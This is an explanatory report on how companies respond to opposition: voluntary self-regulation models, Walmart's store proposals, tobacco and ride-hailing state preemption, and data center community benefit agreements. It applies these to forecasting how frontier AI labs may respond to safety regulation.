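# How AI Firms Manage Opposition and What It Predicts for Safety Regulation

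## What research says about how firms respond to opposition

Nonmarket strategy is what a firm does to influence laws, regulators, activists and public opinion, as distinct from how it competes for customers. One example is a carmaker lobbying against a fuel-economy standard. Most research on the subject concerns older industries such as retail, chemicals and banking, but frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now have similar problems. These labs, which include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, depend on data centers that some towns do not want. Legislators in US states, Washington and Brussels have also written or proposed binding safety rules, which are legal duties concerning severe risks from frontier models, backed by penalties or orders.

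If firms respond to pressure in regular ways, a lab's response to such a rule should be partly predictable. Research has found some regularities, but none of the studies described here tested them on AI regulation, so applying them to the labs is an argument by analogy.

### Private politics, venues and preemption

Firms and their critics sometimes settle conflicts without relying on law or government, which the political economist David Baron (2003) calls "private politics" in a paper of that title. The two sides compete for public support, bargain, and then have to maintain whatever arrangement they reach. Greenpeace Australia, for example, campaigned against Coca-Cola's use of HFCs, refrigerant gases that warm the climate, in its soda machines. Greenpeace could have lobbied the Australian government or the US Congress for a ban, as the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2003) pointed out,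 but it targeted the company directly. Its poster showed Coke's polar bears on a melting ice cap, and it urged people to paste the poster on the machines.

A party that expects to lose in one venue can also try to move the dispute to a legislature, agency, court or level of government where it expects a better result. This is venue shifting, which political scientists usually call venue shopping. Baumgartner and Jones did much to develop the idea. One of their examples is the US tobacco settlement, which cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars. In that case the industry's opponents found the better venue, relying mostly on new legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others then copied.

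Moves between venues can be less calculated than they look. *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, a study of Canadian forest campaigners, describes groups experimenting, learning as they go, and sometimes picking a venue because it suits their own needs and identity. *Lobbying Across Venues* (Jourdain, Hug and Varone, 2017) found that business groups were less willing than public interest groups to shift their efforts from one venue to another.

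One reason firms in a federal system change venue is to seek preemption, in which a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law. Vermont began requiring labels on genetically modified food in July 2016. Before the end of that month, a national labeling law ended Vermont's requirement by barring states from keeping their own rules. The national law also let companies use a scannable code instead of words on the package.

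How much a firm gains from a law passed by a higher level of government depends on whether that law is a floor or a ceiling. A federal floor lets states be stricter, as with the minimum wage, which many states set above the federal level. A federal ceiling, like the food-labeling law, forbids stricter state rules. An industry that faces strict laws in several states may therefore welcome a federal ceiling that imposes real duties, but may see little use in a much weaker federal floor.

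### Volunteering just enough

Firms often adopt standards that no law requires. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains this by adapting an economic model in which an established company invests to keep a rival out of its market. In the paper's version, the firm tries to keep consumers from entering politics. Campaigning for a law takes time and money. If the firm improves its conduct first, a law would add less, and at some point the campaign is no longer worthwhile. The firm improves its conduct only up to that point. Economists call this anticipatory or strategic self-regulation, meaning that a firm adopts voluntary standards to make a binding law less likely or weaker.

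The following example is illustrative, with invented numbers. Activists value a strict rule at 10. A campaign for it costs them 4 and succeeds with probability 0.8. Before they decide whether to campaign, the firm adopts a voluntary standard that is worth *v* to them. If they stay home, they get *v*. If they campaign, they get 10 when they win, still have *v* when they lose, and pay 4 either way:

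0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × *v* − 4

The two options are equally good when 0.8(10 − *v*) = 4, which gives *v* = 5, so an offer worth half as much as the strict rule is enough to stop the campaign. If the campaign's cost falls to 2, the firm has to offer 7.5. In general, to find *v*, divide the campaign's cost by its chance of success and subtract the result from the value of the rule. The firm can therefore also offer less when the campaign is less likely to succeed. At a cost of 4 and even odds, it has to offer only 2. If a campaign costs 8 or more in the original example, activists would not start one even if the firm volunteered nothing, so the firm volunteers nothing.

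The firm will want to make the offer only if it costs less than the campaign it would prevent. Suppose that each unit of *v* costs the firm 1. Doing nothing would bring on a campaign with an expected cost of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the firm gains clearly by offering 5 but only slightly by offering 7.5. If campaigning cost its opponents only 1, the firm would have to offer 8.75, and it would do better to volunteer nothing and risk the campaign. Stronger opposition therefore leads to larger promises only up to a point, beyond which the firm offers nothing and faces a campaign.

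This analysis assumes that activists believe the firm's promise. If they think the firm will keep it with probability *q*, a promised standard of *v* is worth only *qv* to them, so the firm has to promise 5/*q* to stop the campaign. That is 6.25 at *q* = 0.8 and 10, the same as the strict rule, at *q* = 0.5. Below 0.5, only a promise that goes beyond the rule would stop the campaign. A firm that intends to keep its promise would not make one if *q* were below 0.625, because keeping it would cost more than the expected cost of the law. Such a firm has good reason to make its promises more credible, for instance through contracts or outside audits. How well the labs' own voluntary frameworks do this is an empirical question.

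The example also assumes one firm and one group of activists, each of which knows the other's costs and the odds. An industry of several companies is harder to model, because each would like the others to pay for the restraint that protects them all. The example further assumes that the law is all or nothing, that the voluntary standard does not change the law's chances of passing, and that the promise still binds the firm after a failed campaign. If the firm could withdraw the promise as soon as a campaign began, an offer of 4 would be enough.

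Suppose the activists later disband and would need to spend 6 to organize again. The standard needed to deter them from organizing then falls from 5 to 2.5, and a firm that volunteered only to prevent a law has no reason to keep its standard above 2.5. On this logic, voluntary standards should weaken when the threat of legislation recedes.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the main idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Where membership rose, firms cut their releases. This is consistent with the model but does not show why they did so. A company might also cut pollution voluntarily to avoid future liability, head off a boycott, attract fewer inspections, or encourage a tighter standard that hurts its rivals more than itself (Innes and Sam 2008). The last motive matters for any industry whose leaders can bear compliance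 costs more easily than their smaller competitors.

Lyon (2000), one of the model's creators, gives a less flattering account in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, which studies programs that offer firms modest technical help and good publicity from the government for meeting environmental goals. Earlier work had treated these programs as a cheap way to avoid clumsy regulation. Lyon's more general model also allows for the possibility that they are weak tools governments fall back on when political opposition has made an environmental tax impossible. A voluntary program can therefore be a sign either that the threat of law was strong or that it had already failed, and readers need to know the politics around the program to tell which.

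### Walmart and its probes

Between 1998 and 2005, Walmart proposed 1,599 new stores in the United States, and it had opened 1,040 of them by the end of 2007. Opponents protested against 563 of the proposals. In *Trouble in Store*, Ingram, Yue and Rao (2010) asked why such a powerful company met protest so often and so often gave way. Walmart opened about 35% of the stores that drew protests, while the totals imply that it opened about 81% of the rest.

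One line of game theory implies that protests should be rare, because if both sides know who would win, the likely loser concedes at the outset and saves the expense. Ingram and colleagues replied that neither side knows. Even with detailed data on each town, their statistical model identified only 192 of the 563 protests. They argue that Walmart dealt with this uncertainty by using proposals to test whether towns would protest. A proposal cost about $150,000 on a generous estimate, compared with more than $10 million for a store, and dropping one attracted little notice. They found 13 reports of withdrawals in the national press, about 2% of the total.

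Protests were more common in liberal, well-educated towns, which might have been difficult for Walmart anyway. The researchers therefore weighted each proposal by its estimated probability of protest, so that towns with and without protests were similar on the characteristics they had measured. After this adjustment, a protest reduced the chance of a store opening by 64%. Leadership by an organization, such as a citizens' group or a union, reduced it by a further 23%, and a size-cap law elsewhere in the state reduced it by a further 14%. Size-cap laws are municipal limits on floor space that shut out very large stores. They may have worried Walmart more than the loss of any single site, because each one closes a whole town to such stores for as long as it is in force.

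Walmart was more likely to persist when it expected a store to be more profitable, as when the site was far from its existing stores and would take fewer sales from them. When it opened a store after a protest, it gave slightly more to local causes, by an average of $1,886 in a sample of 968 openings between 2004 and 2007. That is almost nothing compared with the cost of a store. Protesters mostly got Walmart to leave, but even that may sometimes have failed to keep it away from local shoppers, since the company could open in the next town and draw the same customers. The study describes this tactic but does not count how often Walmart used it.

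The 64% figure is probably a more reliable guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Weighting cannot correct for unrecorded differences between towns. The list of proposals came from store openings, activists' websites and news searches, so it could easily omit plans that Walmart quietly dropped without any protest, which would make protest look more effective than it was. Walmart's behavior also depended on the fact that proposals cost little and it could usually replace one town with another.

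### Donations, comments and public positions

Walmart made its donations publicly, but companies can also use donations less visibly. US federal agencies must invite and consider comments on the rules they propose, and officials may reasonably give a company's argument more weight if a charity or research group with no stake in the matter also makes it. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) looked for financial ties behind such agreement by matching comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants by corporate foundations. The data covered 892 large firms and about 11,000 nonprofits that had commented at least once.

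After a firm's foundation gave to a nonprofit, the firm and the nonprofit were 76% more likely to comment on the same rule. This estimate compares each pair with itself in other years, so a long-standing tie between, say, a drug company and a medical charity does not explain the increase. Commenting on the same rule is rare, occurring in only 0.175% of all possible combinations of firm, nonprofit and year. Under the strictest controls, the increase was 46%, and donations made just after the comments showed no such link.

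The nonprofit's comments also came to resemble the firm's more closely, by about 6% of a standard deviation on a measure of shared vocabulary, though this effect is small and statistically shaky. The evidence on regulators is stronger. When a recent grantee had commented alongside a firm, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was closer to that firm's comment by 16% of a standard deviation. Accounting for the firm's lobbying of the agency did not change this result.

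Bertrand and colleagues give two possible explanations for these results. Nonprofits may change what they write in return for money, or firms may find groups that already agree with them on an issue and pay for them to be heard. Bertrand and colleagues lean toward the first explanation because comments from the same firm and nonprofit on similar issues were more alike after a grant, but they do not rule out that firms timed grants to when the nonprofit already agreed. Even under the second explanation, an official who does not know about the grant will take the comment for independent support. The study measured the regulator's attention but did not test whether the final rules were worse for the public. Anyone alleging regulatory capture would have to show that they were, because capture means a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence.

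The firms' foundations gave an estimated $251 million a year to nonprofits that commented on the same rules as the firms, about 47% of what the firms spent on lobbying the agencies involved. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), a separate study of giving and congressional politics, estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That is two and a half times what companies gave through political action committees, which collect and pass on campaign money.

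*Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.* (Conway, Hall and colleagues, November 2026) has the most recent evidence on whether companies choose between these channels or use them together. The researchers used a language model to sort through about 52,000 news stories and press releases from 2008 to mid-2025 on 836 companies from the S&P 500 stock index. They found 9,917 occasions on which a company took a side on one of nine partisan issues, such as climate change, abortion or guns. They then compared these stances with records of lobbying and campaign donations.

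Companies that lobby more also tend to donate more, but their public stances follow a different pattern. Among companies of similar size in the same industry, 10% more lobbying was associated with 3.1% more in donations but only 0.7% more stances. Donations had no detectable relation to stances. Donations peaked before elections and lobbying was highest in the middle of a presidential term, while stances followed the news. Across 899 campaigns by advocacy groups against 357 companies, the targeted companies took no more stances in the following six months than before.

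That last result is compatible with Walmart's retreats because it concerns what companies said, while the Walmart study concerned what a company did. Lobbying reports and campaign finance records look like better evidence for forecasting a firm's behavior than its statements on current issues. However, the comparison is mostly between companies, so it does not show that a firm that raises its lobbying budget next year will also give more to candidates. AI regulation was also not among the nine issues studied. A frontier lab's position on an AI safety bill concerns its core business, and only 3% of the stances in the study backed a policy by citing the company's own interests.

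### Five responses and their conditions

A firm facing a demand it dislikes can fight it, move the dispute, bargain, regulate itself or comply. Firms are most likely to fight when a lot of profit depends on the outcome, as with Walmart's more isolated stores, or when buying off the opposition would cost more than the law would. Distrusted firms are also more likely to fight, because they gain little from making promises nobody believes. The same companies tend to spend money on both lobbying and campaigns, so a serious fight over legislation should show up in both.

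Researchers have shown that people move disputes to new venues, but they have written less about when firms do so. The clearest condition is that the new venue must have legal power over the old one. A firm gains more from moving a dispute when it expects the same one in more places, because a single ceiling set by the new venue can end all of them. National companies therefore have more reason than local businesses to seek such a ceiling.

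Firms bargain only when opponents can block or delay something specific and going elsewhere would be costly. Walmart could usually build elsewhere, which may be why protesters often stopped a store, and why Walmart paid little when they failed to stop one. A developer tied to one site will probably pay more. It may sign a community benefit agreement, a contract promising the locality money, services or limits on the developer's conduct.

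Firms have reason to regulate themselves while a law is a real possibility but its supporters must still spend resources to pass it. Once the law passes, supporters no longer save those resources by accepting a voluntary promise, which can at best influence how officials apply the law or whether legislators amend it. Complying is then cheaper than resisting if penalties are likely and a legal challenge is unlikely to succeed, though this is an inference about costs that none of the studies here tested. A firm can also comply with a law while working to narrow it. In 2010 Congress responded to the financial crisis by passing the Dodd-Frank Act, and regulators began writing a rule that lenders keep 5% of the risk on mortgages they sold. Bank of America argued for wider exemptions, as did the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit that promotes access to housing and credit. The bank had given the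 institute $150,000 the year before. Bertrand and colleagues report that the final rule had little force, though they do not allege any deception in this case.

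## Tobacco and ride-hailing: how state law was used to override cities

US cities mostly have only the powers their states give them, so a state legislature can usually override a local rule by passing a law. Tobacco companies began asking legislatures to do this in the 1980s, and Uber and Lyft did the same in the 2010s. Enough time has passed to see how often each campaign succeeded and, for tobacco, how long its gains lasted.

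### Tobacco companies turn to the states

By 2001, 3,292 US municipalities had restricted smoking in some workplaces or public places (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012, *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions*). Tobacco companies expected such rules to cut sales. Ellen Merlo, a Philip Morris executive, wrote in 1994 that people who could not smoke at work, in stores or in restaurants would smoke less.

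The tobacco industry could often stop restrictions in state capitals, but it could not send lobbyists to every city council. "We could never win at the local level," Victor Crawford, a former Tobacco Institute lobbyist, said in 1995. Another Tobacco Institute official said in 1990 that the country had 95,000 local governments and the industry's resources were finite. Both statements come from Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights' *The Tobacco Industry on Why it Needs Preemption* (2017). The group campaigns against smoking and presumably chose the most damaging quotations, but people at three rival companies and their trade association said much the same thing.

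A 1994 Philip Morris presentation set out a four-step plan, according to SourceWatch's wiki page *Legislated smoking bans*. The company would introduce bills to scatter its opponents' resources, seek laws in a few localities that guaranteed places to smoke, sue a large city as a warning to others, and put an initiative on a state ballot. In *California Initiative* (1994), a memo to a senior colleague, Merlo proposed doing most of this in California, starting with a lawsuit against San Francisco. The initiative, Proposition 188, would have replaced stricter local rules with a weaker state law. That November, 71% of voters rejected it.

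State legislatures were more receptive. *Preemption in Tobacco Control* (Crosbie and Schmidt, 2020) describes how the industry lobbied key policymakers, worked through front groups, threatened lawsuits and inserted preemption into other legislation. In many states, the clause that stopped cities from going further was part of a weak statewide smoking law with many exemptions. Legislators could then say they had voted to restrict smoking, while the companies got a limit on local rules. Montana's 2005 smoke-free law, for example, exempted bars and casinos and stopped cities from setting stricter rules, though both provisions expired in 2009.

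*Preemption in Tobacco Control*, a 1997 review by Siegel and colleagues, reports that the industry also added preemption to bills that health advocates had written. Sponsors then had to either drop the bill or accept the loss of cities' powers. For example, the industry added preemption to state bills that resulted from the Synar Amendment, a 1992 federal law that pressed states to stop tobacco sales to minors. Of the state laws that blocked local rules on minors' access to tobacco, 76% took effect between July 1993 and July 1996, according to *Preemptive State Tobacco Control Laws* (1999), published in MMWR, the weekly bulletin of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

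### How many states, and for how long

The CDC bulletin listed 31 states that enacted some form of tobacco preemption between 1982 and 1996. Crosbie and Schmidt counted 25 state laws since the 1980s that preempted local smoke-free rules, but these were not all in force at the same time. According to the CDC's *State Preemption of Local Smoke-Free Laws in Government Work Sites* (2010), 19 states had such a law in force at the end of 2004 and 12 did five years later. Earlier CDC totals were 18, so the peak was probably about 19.

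States had fully repealed ten of the 25 smoke-free preemption laws by the time of Crosbie and Schmidt's study, after an average of 11 years. That average excludes the laws that states kept, so it understates how long these laws typically last. In *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control*, Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues (2025) found that 18 states preempted local smoke-free workplace laws at some point between 1999 and 2021, 11 of them for the whole period.

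Delaware became the first state to repeal smoke-free preemption by legislation, in 2002. Seven legislatures removed it for at least one type of workplace or for restaurants between 2005 and 2009, six of them while passing statewide smoking restrictions. Nevada's voters also repealed their state's preemption clause alongside statewide restrictions. South Carolina's supreme court ruled that state law had not preempted local rules, while Washington's had ruled that its state's law did. Repeal thus tended to come once health advocates could win in the state capital. The tobacco companies had moved the dispute there because advocates were weak at the state level.

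Progress on smoking rules did not spread to other tobacco rules, as these totals from the CDC's *State Preemption of Local Tobacco Control Policies* (2011) show:

| Local rules blocked by state law | States at end of 2000 | States at end of 2010 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Smoking restrictions | 18 | 12 |
| Advertising restrictions | 18 | 18 |
| Limits on youth access | 21 | 22 |
| Any of the three | 28 | 27 |

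According to the CDC, local campaigns on advertising and youth access had lost momentum by the time advocates learned that repeal was possible. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had also cast doubt on whether states and cities could restrict tobacco advertising. Fewer cities were trying to pass such rules, so fewer people had a reason to fight the clauses that blocked them.

When 40 states raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21, seven of them added or widened preemption and none removed it, according to *Preemption in State Tobacco Minimum Legal Sales Age Laws in the US*. A federal tally in ODPHP's *Eliminate policies in states, territories, and DC that preempt local tobacco control policies* counted 31 states with preemption in both 2018 and 2023. The tally includes licensing and leaves out advertising, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1996 count of 31, but it gives no sign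 of a general move away from preemption.

The preemption clauses probably held cities back. Mowery and colleagues found that at the end of 2001, states with preemption had an average of 35 local smoking ordinances, and states without it had 81. The numbers varied so much from state to state that this difference could be due to chance, and states that accepted preemption may have been less inclined to restrict smoking anyway. Changes within states are more informative. In Illinois, two localities passed smoke-free workplace laws while preemption was in force, and 27 did after its repeal. In Louisiana, the numbers were zero and 21. The growing popularity of smoking bans everywhere in those years may account for some of the increase, but Chakraborty and colleagues report that in states that repealed preemption, the rise in local laws began in the year of repeal.

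Philip Morris wanted preemption in all 50 states, and one of its executives, Tina Walls, said the company was "dead serious" about that goal. The industry got preemption of local smoke-free laws in about half the states, often for a decade or more. It also delayed local smoking rules, but many states later passed the statewide bans it had hoped to avoid.

### Uber and Lyft move faster

Uber and Lyft often began operating in a city before officials had decided whether taxi rules applied to them. By the time a council acted, many residents already used the service, and the companies could ask them for help. When New York's mayor proposed a limit on the number of ride-hailing cars in 2015, Uber added a mode to its app that showed long waits or no cars and invited users to email the city. The city shelved the limit but adopted one in 2018.

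Ride-hailing companies could not always rely on their users to defeat local rules. In 2016 Austin's voters kept a requirement that drivers pass fingerprint checks, and Uber and Lyft left the city. They returned in 2017, after Texas passed a law overriding local rules. Mobility Lab, a transportation research group, contrasts this with Oregon, where a similar bill failed after reports that Uber had used software to evade Portland's regulators by showing them fake cars and canceling their rides.

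Elsewhere the companies mostly won. In 2016 Mississippi barred its cities from setting their own taxes, licenses or rules for ride-hailing. Ballotpedia's *Ridesharing preemption conflicts between state and local governments* reports that a Florida law left cities with no authority over the companies, according to the state's league of cities, but required the companies to adopt nondiscrimination policies and zero-tolerance policies on drugs and alcohol. As with tobacco, the state law imposed some duties and prevented cities from imposing stricter ones.

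By May 2017, 45 state legislatures had passed some statewide ride-hailing rules, all since 2013, according to Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *State vs. Local Control at the Center of Legislative Debates* (2017). Not all of these rules displaced local law. By the institute's August 2017 count, as reported by Mobility Lab, 33 states explicitly preempted local regulation and seven more did so in part. National Employment Law Project's *Uber State Interference* (2018) counted 41 states that had taken away some or all local authority. This group campaigns for workers and strongly opposes the companies, but its count nearly matches the university institute's, so a figure of about 40 is fairly secure.

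The tobacco industry took 14 years to win preemption of any kind in 31 states. Uber and Lyft probably moved faster because people liked their product and in many places it was not clearly legal. A single state law could legalize the service and override the cities, so a legislator who opposed the override risked being blamed for the loss of the service. The same popularity makes these laws harder to reverse. Anti-smoking groups could tell legislators that repeal would protect people's health, whereas a city that wants its powers back has to persuade riders that they will not lose a service they use. However, the ride-hailing counts end in 2018, so they give no repeal rate to compare with tobacco's.

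### Proposition 22

In California the companies' main problem was a 2019 state law that made it much harder to treat drivers as independent contractors, who lack most of the rights of employees. The legislature was unlikely to reverse itself, so Uber, Lyft and other app companies took the dispute to voters. They spent $224 million on Proposition 22, according to a CalMatters report cited in GMSR's *California Supreme Court Watch*, and about 59% of voters approved it in November 2020.

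Proposition 22 makes app-based drivers contractors if the companies meet certain conditions. Companies must guarantee drivers 120% of the minimum wage for time spent on trips, but not for time spent waiting. They must contribute to health insurance for people who drive enough hours and insure drivers against injuries at work. The measure also restricts local regulation of drivers. Voters were therefore choosing a package that gave drivers real benefits, even if these were worth less than employment.

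The legislature can amend Proposition 22 only by a seven-eighths vote, or 70 of 80 Assembly members and 35 of 40 senators. This is looser than California's default rule, under which legislators cannot change a voter initiative without voter approval unless the initiative allows it. In practice the difference is small, since six senators can block an amendment. Anyone who wants to undo Proposition 22 will probably have to win another statewide vote, perhaps against another nine-figure campaign.

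Drivers challenged the measure in court. In March 2023 an appeals court upheld most of it but struck down its definition of an amendment, according to California Workplace Law Blog's *California Supreme Court Upholds Proposition 22 as Constitutional* (2024). In July 2024 the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the clause on contractor status in *Castellanos v. State of California* (2024). The court did not decide whether the seven-eighths rule was valid. It also did not decide whether the legislature could extend workers' compensation, the state's insurance system for workplace injuries, to drivers, according to DLA Piper's *California Proposition 22 upheld* (2024).

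The ride-hailing companies succeeded in keeping their drivers as contractors, but the dispute continued. In October 2025 California gave drivers the right to unionize while remaining contractors, as part of a deal that also reduced the companies' insurance requirements.

### The case for uniform rules

Tobacco companies said publicly, usually through other organizations, that preemption would create a level playing field for businesses in different towns and protect bars and restaurants from losing customers. A restaurant could plausibly lose smokers to the next town, but a strict statewide ban would prevent that too, and the industry also fought statewide bans. In 1986 an executive at Brown and Williamson called its record of defeating state smoking restrictions "reasonably good." A Philip Morris marketing director admitted in 1994 that the industry's dire economic predictions had rarely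 come true, according to SourceWatch's *Philip Morris on the truth about the economics of smoking bans*.

Ride-hailing companies had a better argument. Drivers cross city limits, often within a single trip, and needing a separate permit for every suburb would be a burden. The Mississippi Center for Public Policy, which favors the state's preemption law, argues that taxi interests tried to use local government to keep out new competitors. If so, some state laws freed customers from rules that mainly protected taxi owners.

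*Impact of Preemptive Laws on Public Health* (American Public Health Association, 2016) gives the federal ban on smoking in airplanes as a case where uniformity is justified. The ban protects passengers, and an airline could not follow the laws of several states on one flight. Restaurants stay in one place, so the same reasoning clearly does not justify tobacco preemption. Ride-hailing falls in between. A state could have issued one permit valid everywhere and still let cities add safety requirements, which would have removed most of the burden of varied local rules. When New York's legislature opened the rest of the state to ride-hailing in 2017, the companies were already operating in New York City under its own rules for hired cars. They might not have accepted the same trouble for a small town, but this suggests that varied local rules were often burdensome rather than unworkable.

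### What carries over to other industries

In both industries, companies appealed to a higher level of government when local rules seemed likely to spread. Mowery and colleagues note that tobacco companies often introduced preemption bills soon after a state's first local ordinances appeared, or even while cities were still considering them. A forecaster should therefore expect the push for preemption to begin once a few places have strict laws, well before most do. The preempting law will probably impose some duties of its own, because legislators find it easier to replace local rules with a modest standard than with nothing.

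Persistence seems to matter more than success on any one attempt. In their 1996 sessions, state legislatures considered 26 tobacco bills containing preemption and passed two, or one in 13. As an illustration, an industry with those odds each year in one state would have a 55% chance of winning at least once in ten years, assuming each attempt was independent. Opponents have to win every year, and reversing a single loss may take them another decade.

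These cases are a less reliable guide to how often preemption succeeds. Researchers and advocates studied both closely because the campaigns succeeded for years, and would have paid much less attention to an industry that asked a few legislatures for preemption and gave up. The shares of states that agreed, roughly half for smoke-free rules and four-fifths for ride-hailing, are therefore probably too high as estimates for an industry picked at random. This selection should affect the timing and contents of the bills less, although two cases are still a small sample.

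Both industries also had 50 legislatures to approach, so they could lose in Oregon and still win in Texas. AI companies that want to override state AI laws through federal law have only Congress, where most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. They can also try to change who sits in Congress by spending on elections, as the crypto industry has done.

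## Data centers: bargaining with towns and overriding them

Tobacco and ride-hailing companies escaped city rules by going to state legislatures. Companies that build AI data centers have more often had to deal with towns and counties directly, because each project needs permission to use a particular site.

Local governments usually decide whether to permit a data center. Where the zoning code allows data centers "by right," staff approve any plan that meets the written standards. Otherwise the developer needs a rezoning or a special permit, which means public hearings and often a vote by the elected council. State utility regulators decide how electric companies divide the cost of new power lines among their customers, and state legislatures decide whether data centers get exemptions from sales tax. Technology companies often leave the local work to specialist developers, so the firm at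 the hearing may not be the one that will use the building.

### Why towns began to refuse

*Before Breaking Ground*, a September 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, draws on interviews with local officials, utility staff and community advocates. Several of them said that people used to complain about particular things, such as noise, air pollution or how close a building would be to homes, but had come to oppose data centers in general over the previous six to twelve months.

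One local official called the national movement "largely misinformed or uninformed," but residents would have found it hard to inform themselves. Water utilities and environmental advocates told the federation that no standard reports let them check a data center's water or power use against its developer's promises.

Data centers use 5.9% of US electricity and could come to use 20%, according to the World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress*. As the industry grows, households fear that they will have to pay for new power lines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development* cites a national poll in which 70% of Americans opposed a data center nearby, more than opposed a gas plant or nuclear facility. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports a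 smaller majority.

### How many projects opposition has stopped

In the most recent count, Relae reported 16 canceled projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Those 16 represented about $64 billion in planned investment. Local governments formally denied seven and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

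Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, uses a broader measure that includes projects local opposition has only delayed. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 blocked or delayed projects worth about $130 billion, roughly as much as in all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter.

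Because the two organizations measure different things, their figures do not form a single trend. Even the narrower set of figures overstates what the industry has lost, since a developer that cancels a project in one county may build it in another. Data Center Watch also sells some of its reports to people who follow political risk, which gives it a commercial reason to emphasize that risk.

Many local governments have adopted moratoria, temporary bans on new data center applications while officials write rules. Charlotte, North Carolina, for example, adopted a 150-day moratorium in June 2026 but let construction continue on projects it had already approved, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). By late July the Bipartisan Policy Center had found 54 local moratoria, and at least 15 states had considered statewide ones, S&P Global reported. New York's governor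 imposed the first statewide moratorium on data center permits in July.

In June 2026, 86% of those voting in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centers, the first that any US city had passed by ballot. Data Center Watch (2026) noted in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that governments are also increasingly acting before anyone proposes a project. That makes bargaining harder, because a developer cannot offer a fire station in return for a permit if the town is not taking applications.

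### What a community benefit agreement contains

A community benefit agreement starts with something the developer needs, such as a rezoning, a tax break or a guarantee that the rules will not change during construction. A local ordinance covers every data center in the town, and officials take public comment before passing it. An agreement binds only the parties that sign it, and they can negotiate it with less public involvement, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's with all the secret data center agreements?* (2026).

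That August article described a search that had found eight agreements. *Before Breaking Ground* compares ten, nine of which the federation obtained through public records requests. Only Lancaster, Pennsylvania, calls its contract a community benefit agreement. The others have names such as "development agreement" and often deal mainly with taxes or infrastructure. The report describes all ten as executed, but St. Louis was still negotiating its agreement, and Frederick County, Maryland, had only a draft.

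Officials in places with community benefits agreements told the federation that an agreement supplements an ordinance but does not replace it. An agreement with one developer does not stop another from building a data center beside houses if the zoning code allows it. But an agreement can commit a particular company to pay for a particular school, which an ordinance cannot do.

The federation's comparison shows how differently towns have bargained over money:

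| Locality | Payments promised | Tax treatment in the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million over the project's life | 70% property tax rebate for 20 years, worth about $529 million |
| El Paso, Texas | None listed | 80% city property tax rebate; city and county incentives worth up to $550 million |
| Festus, Missouri | $45 million | Equipment tax cut by 100% for 5 years, 95% for the next 10 and 75% for 10 more |
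| Warrenton, Missouri | About $79 million, mostly over 15 years | 75% off most equipment taxes for 15 to 20 years |
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20.25 million | No tax break |
| St. Louis, Missouri | Almost $16 million | No tax break |
| Frederick County, Maryland (draft) | $111 million | No tax break |

In Cedar Rapids the tax rebate is worth about 29 times the community fund. The city could still come out ahead, because it would collect nothing without the project. The project could generate up to $1 billion in property tax, which would leave the city with about $489 million after it paid the rebate and received the $18 million community fund. If the city had refused the rebate and the company had come anyway, it would have kept the full $1 billion. Ignoring the cost of public services and how long the money takes to arrive, the rebate was worth offering only if the chance of the company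 coming without it was below about 49%.

Town officials rarely know that probability, and the company has no reason to tell them. One official told the federation that data centers will not come without incentives. Tech Policy Press' *Community benefits from a hyperscale data center are a mighty tall order* argues instead that developers should pay their taxes before anyone discusses extra benefits. It notes that ten states each lose more than $100 million a year to sales tax exemptions for data centers.

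All ten deals in the comparison were with local governments, but residents can also negotiate for themselves. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) describes how local coalitions in San Francisco won housing commitments and job-training money from a large development. A city that signs an agreement has to avoid demands that would let the developer claim a regulatory taking, meaning that the government has in effect taken its property without paying. A neighborhood group does not face that legal risk, but it cannot grant a permit.

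Most of the agreements give a party that breaks a promise time to fix the problem, from 15 days in DeKalb, Illinois, to 90 in Marysville, Ohio. After that, the other side can usually end the agreement, seek damages or go to mediation or court. Lancaster has better protection than most because a bank's letter of credit guarantees the developer's payments. Marysville can recover up to three years of taxes if the data center stops operating for more than a year. Pima County, Arizona, has much less protection because its developer pays the listed contributions at its sole discretion, and the county cannot ask a court to make the company keep its promises.

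The federation concluded that none of the agreements contained binding requirements on jobs, but its own comparison includes counterexamples. El Paso can reduce the developer's tax incentive if the developer employs fewer than 50 people, and Warrenton can increase the company's payments in lieu of taxes if it provides fewer than 70 jobs. Promises about what happens when a data center closes are harder to judge, because several interviewees knew of no data center that had closed.

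Secrecy can begin long before a deal exists. Companies have asked local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) and have used code names for their projects, so residents may not learn who is coming, how much water and power the project will need or what tax break the company has requested until the proposal appears on an agenda. It can also continue after the deal is signed. DeKalb treats building plans as confidential and must let the developer review and redact documents requested under public records law.

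### The $110 million offer in Maryland

Frederick County shows how a large offer can fail. The property developer Catellus plans a campus there on the site of an old aluminum smelter. Catellus' *Hyperscale Data Center Campus* describes a 2,100-acre campus with 17.4 million square feet of approved data centers and 2.4 gigawatts of power under development.

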